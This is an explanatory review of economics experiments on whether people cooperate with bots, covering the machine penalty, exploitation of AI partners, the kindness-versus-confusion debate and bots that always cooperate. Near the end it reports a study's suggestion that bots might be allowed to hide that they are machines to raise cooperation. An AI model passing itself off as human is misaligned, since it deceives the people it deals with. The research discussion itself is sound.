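# Human cooperation with AI bots that are known not to maximise their own payoff

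## What a player can be told about a bot, and why it might matter

Researchers in economics and psychology study cooperation by paying people to play short games in which each player can give up some money to make the group as a whole better off. In a growing number of these experiments, one player is a bot, a software agent that makes its own moves. The game credits the bot with money or points as it would any other player, and that sum is the bot's payoff. People often cooperate less when they know that their partner is a machine, a drop called the machine penalty. A narrower question is how people behave when they also learn that the machine does not aim to maximise its own payoff, either because nobody collects the payoff or because the machine's designers gave it some other goal.

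In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that people mostly stop caring how much a machine earns when they know that no human collects its money. People do seem to cooperate more with a machine that has a goal other than profit. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that people opened with cooperation more often against an algorithm that copied human play than against one that maximised its own profit, at least when the game was likely to end soon. They cooperated most with other people. The two algorithms also played differently, so how they were described may not fully explain the difference in cooperation.

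### Five games and what they measure

Most of the evidence comes from five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each member receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns the most by contributing nothing. Bartoš and Levely (2023) point out in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that with two players the game reduces to a prisoner's dilemma.

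In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, and the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three. The second player then decides how much to send back. A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing. In practice, according to a meta-analysis that Bartoš and Levely cite, first players send about half of what they have and second players return about 37% of what they receive. When the money is tripled, the first player gets back about £1.11 for every pound sent.

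In the dictator game, which is simpler still, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Dictators give away around 20% on average, according to *Social Preferences*, a review of the field by Fehr and Charness (2024). In the ultimatum game, the recipient, called the responder, can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, but many reject uneven offers. Proposers tend to anticipate this and offer enough that responders end up with roughly 40%.

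Players who cared only about their own money would make none of these gifts and refusals, at least when they play once and anonymously. Economists explain this behaviour by social preferences. Fehr and Charness define a person as having social preferences if their utility (how much they value an outcome) depends on the material payoff of at least one other player as well as on their own. The dependence can be negative, as when a responder refuses a mean offer, giving up money to make the proposer poorer. Economists have built models on this definition that include fairness, kindness and guilt.

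Games differ in how cleanly they measure such preferences. In the dictator game, the giver doesn't have to guess what the recipient will do, so the gift reflects concern for the recipient, or perhaps a wish to follow a norm. Money sent in the trust game can reflect the same concern, but also a hope of profit or a tolerance for risk. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma likewise combines a guess about the partner's move with concern for the partner's earnings. When the partner is a machine, players may not know how it chooses or whether anyone gains from its winnings. The experimenter's instructions can answer either question or leave both open.

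### Identity, beneficiary and objective

Identity disclosure means telling a player that the partner is a machine, which can be done without explaining how the machine behaves. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. The experimenters labelled the bot either human or AI and programmed it to contribute everything, to match the group's average from the previous round, or to contribute nothing. Participants were not told which rule it followed, so those who saw the AI label knew only that the fourth player was a machine. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not.

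Beneficiary disclosure means telling a player who, if anyone, receives the money that the machine earns. Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of 160 behavioural studies with machine players. Two studies passed the earnings to the machine's programmer and seven to a person who had no part in the task. In fourteen, participants learned that the machine itself earned the money, and in five that nobody did. The other 132 gave no information about who received the earnings, so it is hard to know whose money, if anyone's, their participants thought they were taking.

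Objective disclosure means telling a player what goal the bot pursues or which rule it follows. Blonski and colleagues did this with 1,847 online participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before play, each participant learned whether the opponent was another human, an algorithm that imitated human behaviour, or an algorithm that maximised profit. The imitator picked one person at random from the human-only games and sampled from that person's moves in comparable situations. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train the profit maximiser to earn as much as it could against the imitator.

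These kinds of information are easy to confuse. One of the studies in which the machine "earned" the money told participants that the machine was "programmed to make as much money as possible for itself". This describes an objective, but von Schenk and colleagues classify it as information about who gets the money, and a participant could have read it either way. But people can distinguish the two ideas when asked. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues cite, agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement that machines behave as if they desire money, because someone programmed them that way, averaged 65.

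A bot can be "non-materialistic" in two senses. Either nobody collects its earnings, or it pursues something other than its earnings, such as the joint total or resemblance to human play. In the experiment by Blonski and colleagues, neither algorithm's earnings went to anyone, since the money stayed in the research budget. The profit maximiser was therefore non-materialistic only in the first sense. The instructions did not mention where the money went, and the researchers suppose that participants usually take such silence to mean that no human gets it.

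Conversely, a bot that does not aim to earn money can still earn it for a human. Von Schenk and colleagues used such a bot in one condition of their own experiment. It imitated human choices, and its programmer, one of the experimenters, took its earnings for the research budget. It is clearer to use the term "non-materialistic bot" only for the bot's objective and to describe separately where its earnings go.

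### One round, worked through

The payoffs used by Blonski and colleagues show exactly where each kind of information could matter. In each cell, the player's points come first and the bot's second.

| | Bot cooperates | Bot defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 90, 90 | 0, 120 |
| Player defects | 120, 0 | 40, 40 |

Suppose a player and a bot meet for a single round. Let p be the probability that the player thinks the bot will cooperate. Let a be the weight the player puts on the bot's payoff, so that at a = 0.5 the player values a point for the bot as much as half a point of their own. The player picks the move with the higher expected total of their own points plus a times the bot's points.

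If the bot cooperates, cooperating in return costs the player 30 points (90 instead of 120) and brings the bot 90 (90 instead of nothing). If the bot defects, cooperating costs the player 40 points (nothing instead of 40) and brings the bot 80 (120 instead of 40). The expected cost is 30p + 40(1 − p), which comes to 40 − 10p. The expected benefit to the bot is 90p + 80(1 − p), or 80 + 10p. Cooperation is worthwhile if a times the benefit at least covers the cost, that is, if

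a ≥ (40 − 10p) / (80 + 10p).

The threshold is 1/2 for a player who is certain that the bot will defect. It falls as p rises, reaching 1/3 for a player who is certain that the bot will cooperate.

Disclosure can pull on this inequality in two directions. Take a player with a = 0.4 who gives the bot an even chance of cooperating. The bar is then 0.41, and the player defects, though only just. Now tell this player that the bot aims at the highest joint earnings, and suppose that p climbs to 0.9. The bar drops to 0.35 and the player cooperates. But suppose the player also hears that nobody collects the bot's points, and concludes that points for the bot are worth nothing. With a at zero, cooperating costs between 30 and 40 points and brings nothing that the player values. No belief about the bot can repair that in a single round, not even certainty that it will cooperate. (When another round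 may follow, a player with no concern for the bot can still have reason to cooperate, for the sake of later earnings.)

Von Schenk and colleagues estimated a, the weight people put on a partner's share, from repeated choices between two ways of dividing money. A participant who was ahead of a human partner would give up about £0.53 to raise the partner's payoff by £1. The figure was about £0.31 for a machine whose money went to a human, and close to zero for a machine with no human beneficiary. A weight of 0.53 is enough for cooperation whatever the player believes the bot will do. Even for a player who is certain that the bot will cooperate, the bar is a third, so 0.31 falls slightly short and zero falls far short. These figures are averages over people who differ a great deal, so one just under the bar does not mean that nobody would cooperate.

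A single weight is too simple, and it overstates how much people value a human partner's payoff, because that value depends on who has more. The model that Fehr and Charness set out has one weight for a player who is ahead and another for a player who is behind, with the rest of the weight on the player's own payoff. For human partners, von Schenk and colleagues put the weight at 0.35 when ahead (the source of the £0.53) and at −0.07 when behind. A lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma ends up far behind, with nothing against 120, and so takes no pleasure in the other player's gain.

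With both weights in the calculation, the average player would cooperate with a human in this game only if at least 80% sure that the human would cooperate too. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis in which the average weights from dictator experiments are 0.39 when ahead and −0.27 when behind. These give a similar threshold, about 81%. So beliefs matter much more than the one-weight formula suggests, if the player cares about the partner at all. For a machine without a human beneficiary, the weight when ahead is still roughly zero, so the average player would not cooperate even if certain that the machine would.

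### Distrust and exploitation

A low cooperation rate with bots could thus come from a low p or a low a, and a count of moves doesn't show which. Players who defect because they expect the bot to defect distrust it, while players who defect even though they expect it to cooperate are exploiting it. Better information about the bot's intentions might remove the distrust, but it confirms to would-be exploiters that the bot is an easy target.

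One way to separate them is to use a game in which one player doesn't have to guess what the other will do. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, distinguish simultaneous games, where both players have to guess, from sequential ones, where the second mover already knows what the first has done. If the second mover in a trust game keeps everything, distrust can't be the reason. The other way is to keep the game simultaneous and ask the players what they expect their partner to do.

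In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues told participants that their partner was either an anonymous human or an AI system whose developers meant it to reason much as humans do. In their trust game, a second mover whose partner had cooperated chose between 70 points for each player and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the partner. The even split was chosen by 75% of second movers with a human partner and 34% with an AI. Expectations do not explain the difference, since 79% had expected cooperation from a human first mover and 83% from an AI.

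In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. Slightly fewer expected the AI to cooperate (52%, against 59% for the human), but the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with the human and only 54% with the AI. Among those who expected defection, the paper's counts give almost identical cooperation rates, 7 out of 41 with a human and 8 out of 49 with an AI. If people had expected cooperation from the AI as often as from the human, and otherwise behaved as they did, about 38% would have cooperated with it. By this estimate, lower expectations account for about 3 of the 13 percentage points, and exploitation accounts for the rest.

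Karpus and colleagues used a stag hunt to test whether people exploit AI simply because they like to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns only 50 points, compared with 100 for mutual cooperation. Someone who wanted above all to finish ahead of the machine would still defect. Cooperation was 86% with humans and 80% with the AI, again not a significant difference. People took advantage of the AI mostly when doing so earned them more points.

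An overall cooperation rate can hide exploitation, which here means defecting against a partner one expects to cooperate. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 participants played prisoner's dilemmas against partners labelled as human or AI, and predicted their partner's choices. Cooperation was 52% with humans and 49% with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. But exploitation made up 29.5% of defections against humans and 40.6% of those against AI. As a share of all choices, exploitation was about 14% with humans and 21% with AI, while defection against an expected defector was about 34% with humans and 30% with AI. Participants trusted the AI partners slightly more but exploited them more often, and the two differences partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

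As Bazazi and colleagues acknowledge, some players who expect the bot to defect, and defect themselves, would have defected anyway. They do distrust the bot, but they would have exploited it if they had expected it to cooperate. The method can't distinguish them from players who defect only because of distrust, so the share of defections that appears to come from distrust is an upper limit on the share that reassurance could prevent.

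People may still exploit a machine when a human benefits from its play. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, had people play with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. They cooperated with it as readily as with a human partner in single-round games, but less in repeated games, where they were more likely to defect on the agent when they expected it to cooperate. This fits the £0.31 that people would give up for a machine with a person behind it, which is well above zero but well below the £0.53 for a person they face directly.

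It is less clear why people feel free to do this. Guilt may be part of the reason. In another game designed by Karpus and colleagues, one player could take a risk to help the other, with nothing extra to gain. Among players who had been helped, 43% returned the favour when the other player was a human and 22% when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a human.

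The authors also suggest that cooperation between people may rest on mutual sacrifice, with each side giving up a selfish gain it could have taken. People who think a machine only carries out the objective someone gave it would then see no sacrifice in its cooperation and feel they owe it nothing in return. The authors offer this as a hypothesis for later experiments. If it is right, telling players that a bot's designers built it to be generous could lower a while raising p.

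## Computer partners that earn nothing: kindness or confusion?

Many people pay into the pot of a public goods game even when every other member of the group is a computer and nobody collects the computers' earnings. People who feel they owe a machine nothing should give nothing in this situation, and economists have argued for more than twenty years about why so many still contribute. They mainly wanted to know why people give to one another, and a group of computers seemed a good way to remove kindness as a motive.

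In public goods games between people, contributions usually start well above zero and fall over the rounds. Two hypotheses could explain this. According to the prosocial-preference hypothesis, most people care about the others in their group and a minority do not. The majority start out hopeful, then contribute less when they notice others free-riding (sharing the pot without paying in). According to the confused-learner hypothesis, people care about their own earnings but don't see at first that keeping the money earns them more, and they contribute less as they learn this.

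Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion by changing how players earned money. In one version of the game, group members competed for a fixed set of prizes, and whoever contributed least got the largest. Contributing could no longer make the group richer, so Andreoni attributed any contributions to confusion. He found that kindness and confusion were about equally important. But the prizes made this a different game, and many contributions in the ordinary game, especially in the later rounds, could have come from either one.

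### Groups made up of computers

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) kept the ordinary rules but replaced the other players with computers for some participants. Twenty undergraduates at the University of Arizona played in groups of four people, and 32 others each played with three computers. Each participant had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token kept was worth one cent, while a token put in the pot paid half a cent to each of the four group members. Participants therefore lost half a cent on every token they contributed, whatever the others did.

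Those 32 participants read that the other players were "robots" following pre-set instructions, and that their own choices would not affect the robots' play. Before each round they also saw how many tokens the robots were about to contribute, a total that matched what three average members of the human groups had put in. The instructions described each robot as having an account and promised a return to every member of the group, but did not mention what would happen to the robots' earnings. So the participants knew that their partners were machines and how the machines would behave, but had to work out that no person would collect the money.

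Participants contributed 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with robots. Houser and Kurzban divided the second figure by the first and attributed 54% of the giving in human groups to confusion. Some participants were plainly confused, including one who wrongly said afterwards, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange".

Between the first and tenth rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with robots and from 62% to 51% with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole fall in the human groups. But the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 37. If confusion was the same in both, kindness must have more than doubled. It seems more likely that people learned faster with the robots, since they knew the robots' total in advance and could see that contributing their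 own tokens only cost them money. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the incentives may have been clearer in that condition, in which case they underestimated confusion in the human groups.

Other researchers have looked for confusion in the decline in contributions. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, withheld the information that participants needed to understand the game, so that they could learn only by trial and error. This learning accounted for 41% of the change in contributions in a standard game, which they treat as a lower bound. In a later version of the paper, Bayer and colleagues (2012) concluded that confusion and learning could not account for all of the cooperation or its decline. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, give learning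 a larger role, based on 237 published games. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, also give it a larger role, based on experiments that separated information about players' own payoffs from information about what the rest of the group had done. Most experiments provide the two together.

### Matching the contributions of a random number generator

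Many people give more when others give more, and economists usually take such conditional cooperation as a sign of fairness. They measure it with the strategy method, in which each player states what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers as well as with humans. With computers, participants fell into the same types as people do with human partners, and about half were conditional cooperators. How individuals played with computers correlated with how they played with humans. Participants who misunderstood how to earn the most cooperated more, and passing the standard control questions did not guarantee that a participant understood the game.

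The early strategy-method studies with computers had only 40 and 72 participants. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the exercise with 845 participants in Lausanne, who each filled in one table for a human group and one for a computer group. The instructions were more explicit than Houser and Kurzban's. Participants learned that each computer would contribute a random amount, independently of everything else, and that their decisions would affect only their own earnings. They then had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group "with the computer only".

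| | With humans | With computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution, as a share of the endowment | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders, who entered zero throughout | 10% | 17% |

Participants contributed 89% as much to computers as to humans. Only 7% matched the contributions of humans and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should. Another 9% gave nothing to either, and 65% cooperated conditionally with both.

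The form may have encouraged some of this. As Burton-Chellew and colleagues recognise, a table with 21 boxes, one for each possible average, suggests that the right answer varies from box to box. They tested one version of this concern by filling in the boxes with zeros beforehand for 64 participants, but 70% changed the entries to give something to the computers. The suggestion may still help to explain why the figure is so much higher than Houser and Kurzban's 54%, which comes from ordinary contributions over repeated rounds.

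### Does giving to a computer show confusion?

The argument from these experiments is that giving to computers measures misunderstanding of the game. A contribution to a group of computers benefits no other person, so concern for others can't explain it. It also costs the contributor money, so self-interest can't explain it unless the contributor has misunderstood the game. People presumably misunderstand the game just as often when they play with humans, so an equal amount of the giving in human groups must come from misunderstanding too.

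Each step is open to doubt. Somebody may benefit, because any money a participant doesn't earn stays in the research budget. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that participants may have wanted to help the experimenters or avoid looking greedy to them. Some participants may also have understood the instructions but not believed them. In this argument, "confusion" covers every motive that the researchers have not ruled out.

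People may also give to computers out of habit, because they have learned to do their share in groups. In one study that Burton-Chellew and colleagues cite, participants who agreed more strongly that they had treated computers "as if they were playing with humans" also cooperated more with the computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that if habit can lead people to give to computers, it can also lead them to give to strangers in anonymous, one-off games, so giving to humans in the laboratory doesn't reveal a concern for their welfare either. They make the same argument about disbelief, since a participant who doubts that the computers are computers might equally doubt that the humans are human. These replies are a good defence of their main point, that choices in these games are poor evidence of social preferences, but they don't show that the people who gave to computers were confused.

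People may also treat a computer as a social partner. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (2023) reports that participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human, but less often with a roulette wheel. They had no information about how the computer worked, and the paper suggests they thought that, unlike a roulette wheel, it could take account of their earlier choices. Someone who believes this might cooperate for purely selfish reasons. That explanation is less plausible for Houser and Kurzban's robots or the random computers in Lausanne, because those participants knew that nothing they did could influence the machines.

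A more direct approach is to check whether people understand the game. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, a modified repeat of the 2016 study in which nobody could start until they had answered every question in a quiz about the incentives. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other still misunderstood the game. They concluded that social preferences explain much of the giving to humans, and that social norms may be the main motive for giving to computers.

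The measured rate of confusion depends heavily on the question. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most, given that the others had put in 30 units. The 2016 study asked whether the best contribution depends on what the others contribute. Anyone who fully understands the game should answer "nothing" to the first question and "no" to the second. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got the 2016 question wrong, after passing the quiz. A player might know that giving nothing is best when the others' contributions are fixed, yet believe that a generous contribution could influence what the others give in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite a study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and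 Wengström, in which about 40% failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues'.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues ran no comparison group with a shorter quiz and so can't tell whether the quiz reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues have replied to both letters. They state their position in the title of their reply to Strømland and colleagues, "Confusion should be minimized rather than used to explain cooperation".

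A simpler test, which the quiz dispute leaves out, is to explain the game to some participants and see whether they give less. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo and colleagues (2023) told some participants which choices would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. This had no significant effect on contributions. If many people gave only because they had not worked out which choice would earn them the most, the explanation should have reduced their giving, unless they missed or misunderstood it.

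The evidence suggests that misunderstanding is common and raises contributions, but the estimates of 41%, 54% and 89% measure different things. The first concerns changes over time, and the other two assume that every contribution to a computer is a mistake. Participants in von Schenk and colleagues' study put almost no value on a machine's unclaimed earnings, which gives some support to the confusion reading. They chose between simple divisions of money, which are harder to misread than a public goods game. If people gave to computers mainly out of habit or politeness, we would expect them to do so there too.

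### Bots that always cooperate

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, tried to decide between the two hypotheses with bots that cooperate unconditionally, which they call zealots. They recruited 964 undergraduates at Yunnan University of Finance and Economics in China for a series of prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner in every round. The change of partner removes any reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds. (In a repeated game, a partner known to cooperate whatever happens would give a selfish player no such reason either.)

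In the main version, mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection earned nothing. A lone defector gained 4 points and a lone cooperator lost 2. Each point was worth half a yuan. A student playing against a zealot could therefore earn 4 points by defecting or 2 by cooperating.

One group of 122 students played three treatments of 15 rounds, twice each, in an order that varied between sessions. In the control treatment, they played with one another. In the second, they played with zealots, but the screen looked the same as in the control treatment. In the third, the screen described the partner as "a player who consistently chooses Strategy 1 in all interactions", where Strategy 1 meant cooperating. The students then knew that the partner always cooperated, but not that it was a bot.

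A separate group of 120 students played only 15 rounds, all against zealots. Their screen described the partner as "a bot that always chooses Strategy 1" and that "cannot receive experimental money from you". They therefore learned at the same time that the partner was a machine, that it always cooperated, and that it earned nothing.

Shen and colleagues repeated all four treatments with 242 other students and reduced the benefit of cooperation. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, and a lone defector gained 3. The remaining 480 students took part in another experiment that mixed zealots with human partners.

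| Partner | What students read about the partner | Cooperation, main payoffs | Cooperation, smaller benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another student | Nothing | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Zealot | Nothing | 31.3% | 24.2% |
| Zealot | A "player" who always cooperates | 32.8% | 27.2% |
| Zealot | A bot that always cooperates and gets no money | 17.3% | 11.0% |

With both sets of payoffs, students cooperated significantly more with undeclared zealots than with one another or with declared bots. Their cooperation rates with fellow students and with declared bots did not differ significantly.

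The comparison is less clean than the table suggests, because the separate group saw only one treatment while the other students played up to 90 rounds. Order mattered in the control treatment. When that treatment came first, students cooperated with one another about 21% of the time, slightly more than the 17.3% for declared bots. When students began with the "player" who always cooperates, they cooperated about 32% of the time, almost the same as the overall average. Order is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 33% to 17%.

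In the English translation of the instructions, one sentence gives both players 2 points for mutual defection, although the table below it correctly gives zero. If the Chinese original had the same mistake, it could have added to the confusion being studied. But every student had to work out the points for mutual defection before playing.

### What each hypothesis explains

The drop from 33% to 17% is the best evidence for prosocial preferences. Both groups knew that their partner would cooperate, and both faced the same payoffs, so confusion about the payoffs should have affected them equally. Some people mistake a public goods game for one in which they earn more by cooperating when others cooperate. That mistake could explain why students cooperated more with zealots than with one another, but it should have led them to cooperate just as much when they knew the zealot was a bot.

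Shen and colleagues argue that the prosocial-preference hypothesis fails too, because students who care about fairness should have cooperated almost always with a partner certain to cooperate. That asks too much of the hypothesis. Take the model from the previous section, in which a player who is ahead puts a weight r on the partner's payoff and 1 − r on their own. Cooperating with a zealot gives each side 2 points, which the player values at 2. Defecting gives the player 4 and the zealot −2, and the player values this at

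4(1 − r) − 2r = 4 − 6r.

Cooperation is the better choice only if r is at least 1/3. With the smaller benefit, the comparison is between 1 and 3 − 5r, so r must be at least 0.4. The average weight that von Schenk and colleagues found for human partners was 0.35, close to both thresholds. This is consistent with many students defecting, and with fewer cooperating when the benefit was smaller.

If a bot earns nothing, r should be zero and nobody should cooperate with it. Yet people cooperated in 17% of choices with the larger benefit and 11% with the smaller one. By Houser and Kurzban's method, confusion would account for 53% (17.3/32.8) of the cooperation with a supposed human who always cooperates, given the larger benefit. This is close to their own figure of 54%, but the figure for the smaller benefit is 40%.

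Confusion probably doesn't explain all of this cooperation. A student who played against a zealot saw in every round that defection earned 4 points and cooperation 2, so a confused student should have learned quickly. But with the main payoffs, cooperation with declared bots barely changed, from 18.3% in the first round to 17.5% in the last. With the smaller benefit, it fell from 19.2% to 13.3%. Habit or a social norm seems a better explanation for the students who kept cooperating to the end.

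Students cooperated about as often with declared bots as with fellow students. Shen and colleagues also treat this as evidence against the prosocial-preference hypothesis, since students should care less about a bot. But cooperating with the bot benefited no one else, and the bot was certain to cooperate, while fellow students mostly defected. That certainty could have raised cooperation by about as much as the lack of a beneficiary lowered it.

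After the game, students chose between ways of dividing points with another party, and Shen and colleagues classified them by their choices. Most were either prosocial or individualistic, meaning mainly concerned with their own points. The prosocial students accounted for most of the difference between treatments.

| Main payoffs | Individualistic students | Prosocial students |
| --- | --- | --- |
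| Cooperation with fellow students | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| Cooperation with a "player" who always cooperates | 17.0% | 48.1% |
| Cooperation with a declared bot | 11.9% | 28.0% |
| Median points per round against that "player" | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Median points per round against a declared bot | 3.87 | 3.60 |

The prosocial students earned less by cooperating, but even they finished well ahead of the zealots. The comparison between groups is weak, though, because the questionnaires differed. Students in the bot group divided points with a bot that they were told would receive no money, while the others divided points with a fellow participant. The lower prosocial scores in the bot group may therefore reflect the recipient rather than the students. Even so, 45 of the 120 students in the bot group still counted as prosocial. The choices were simple, with little to misunderstand, and nobody stood to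 gain from the students' generosity. This fits a habit or norm of sharing better than it fits confusion, and it does not fit easily with the near-zero weights that von Schenk and colleagues found.

### Knowing the rule and knowing the partner

When every partner was a zealot, students cooperated at almost the same rate whether or not they were told that a "player" always cooperated (32.8% if told, 31.3% if not). Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of the partner's cooperation had little influence. But students saw the result of every round, so those who had not been told would soon have noticed that everyone they met cooperated. In the first round, 22% of the students who had not been told cooperated, compared with 30% of those who had. By the last round, the figures were 31% and 33%.

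Information mattered more when zealots were rare. In the further experiment, a partner was a zealot with a probability between 25% and 75%. At 25%, students cooperated 27.6% of the time with partners identified on screen as unconditional cooperators, but only 11.0% of the time when no partners were identified. At 75%, the rates were 25.2% and 20.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. Experience can replace disclosure when nearly all partners behave alike, but not when a player meets strangers who behave differently from one another. Larger groups have so far been studied only in theory. In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) modelled many-player stag hunts mathematically and found that a minority of zealots helps cooperation to get started but lowers the level at which it settles.

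None of these mixed treatments told students that the zealots were bots, so the evidence on the effect of that information comes from the separate groups of 120. Their screen described the partner as a machine and gave it no earnings, unlike the screen about a "player" who always cooperates. Either difference could have halved cooperation. Students may have stopped caring about points that nobody would collect. Or they may have admired a person who gave up 2 points every round to cooperate, and seen no such sacrifice in a bot, much as Karpus and colleagues suggest. Shen and colleagues mention the possibility that students were responding to "genuine altruistic motives". The experiment had no group that read only that the partner was a bot and always cooperated, and none in which a person received the bot's money. Both would have helped to separate these explanations.

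## Telling people that the partner is a machine

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the students who were told their partner was a bot also learned other things about it at the same time. To measure the effect of the word "bot", researchers have to change only the label. They also need a program that cooperates well, because people have good reason to defect against one that cooperates badly, whether they think it is a person or a machine.

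Computer scientists developed S++, a program of this kind, for repeated games. It can learn to cooperate within a few rounds, while many learning algorithms need thousands. When researchers compared 25 algorithms over a wide range of two-player games, only S++ ranked near the top on every measure. In four repeated games with people, however, S++ and its human partner reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People also failed to cooperate consistently with one another, so S++ matched them even at this low rate.

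S++ has a set of strategies and keeps using one as long as it earns at least the aspiration level, the payoff S++ treats as good enough. Otherwise it tries others. The aspiration level starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and drops if the partner keeps defecting. In practice, S++ rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection. It is a materialistic bot, since it judges strategies by its own points and cooperates because that earns it more points.

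### True and false labels

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) used S++ to separate the effect of how a partner plays from the effect of what people think the partner is. The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, which was another person for about half the participants and S++ for the rest. In each group, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told others the opposite.

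| Actual partner | Participants who read "human" | Participants who read "bot" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 170; cooperation fell during the game | 180; cooperation was lower and also fell |
| S++ | 160; cooperation was highest overall and stayed steady | 188; cooperation was lower but stayed steady |

Across both labels, participants cooperated 46% of the time with S++ and 41% of the time with humans. Revealing that S++ was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, more than the difference between the partners themselves. S++ did better than a human when it was labelled as one, mostly because it kept cooperation going while cooperation between people decayed. Under its true label, it lost this whole advantage and matched humans labelled as human only late in the game, after cooperation between people had fallen a long way.

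Bad play by the program can't explain this penalty, because people also cooperated less with humans they took for bots. The measured penalty could be too small if some participants didn't believe what they read about their partner. After the game, the researchers asked participants to recall what they had read and excluded ten who got it wrong, but someone who remembered a false label without believing it would have passed.

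In the first round, when players knew nothing about their partner except the label, it made no significant difference to cooperation. In the second and third rounds, players cooperated significantly less with a supposed bot, whether their partner had cooperated or defected before. This timing counts against the idea that people distrust bots, since fear of a defection should matter most before the partner has made a move. But the difference between the rounds could be chance, because the label's coefficient was 0.13 in the first round and 0.47 in the second, with standard errors of about 0.15.

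The partner's behaviour also affected players' cooperation more than the label did. In the second round, a partner's earlier cooperation had a coefficient of 0.98, about twice that of the label. But Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect shrank as players gained experience over the 50 rounds.

S++ itself may have contributed to the persistent gap. Its aspiration level fell further when participants knew it was a bot, because they defected against it more. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, which gives the person less reason to cooperate. A slight initial reluctance could therefore grow over 50 rounds. The ten-point gap measures the label's effect on the whole interaction, which may be larger than its effect on a person's attitude.

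The paper does not break down earnings by condition, but people who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.52 for human partners and 0.58 for bots. This doesn't prove that a given player would have earned more by cooperating more often, because a player with a cooperative partner will tend both to cooperate and to earn well.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty without hiding that the partner was a bot. They told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and that the data suggested people did better if they treated it "as if it were a human". These people behaved much like those who had received no advice. The advice appealed to their own interest but didn't tell them how the bot would play, what it was built to pursue or who received its money. It therefore gave them little new reason to expect cooperation from the bot, and none to care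 about its points. The researchers propose that later studies describe a bot's learning ability and "prosocial tendency", which would come closer to disclosing its objective.

This left concealment as the only remedy that worked. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because the question would give it away. People would have to agree in advance on when bots may hide what they are, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a screen makes an audition fairer to the musicians as well as more efficient, while a hidden bot may gain efficiency by showing less respect for the person it deceives.

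### Relying on a machine without returning the favour

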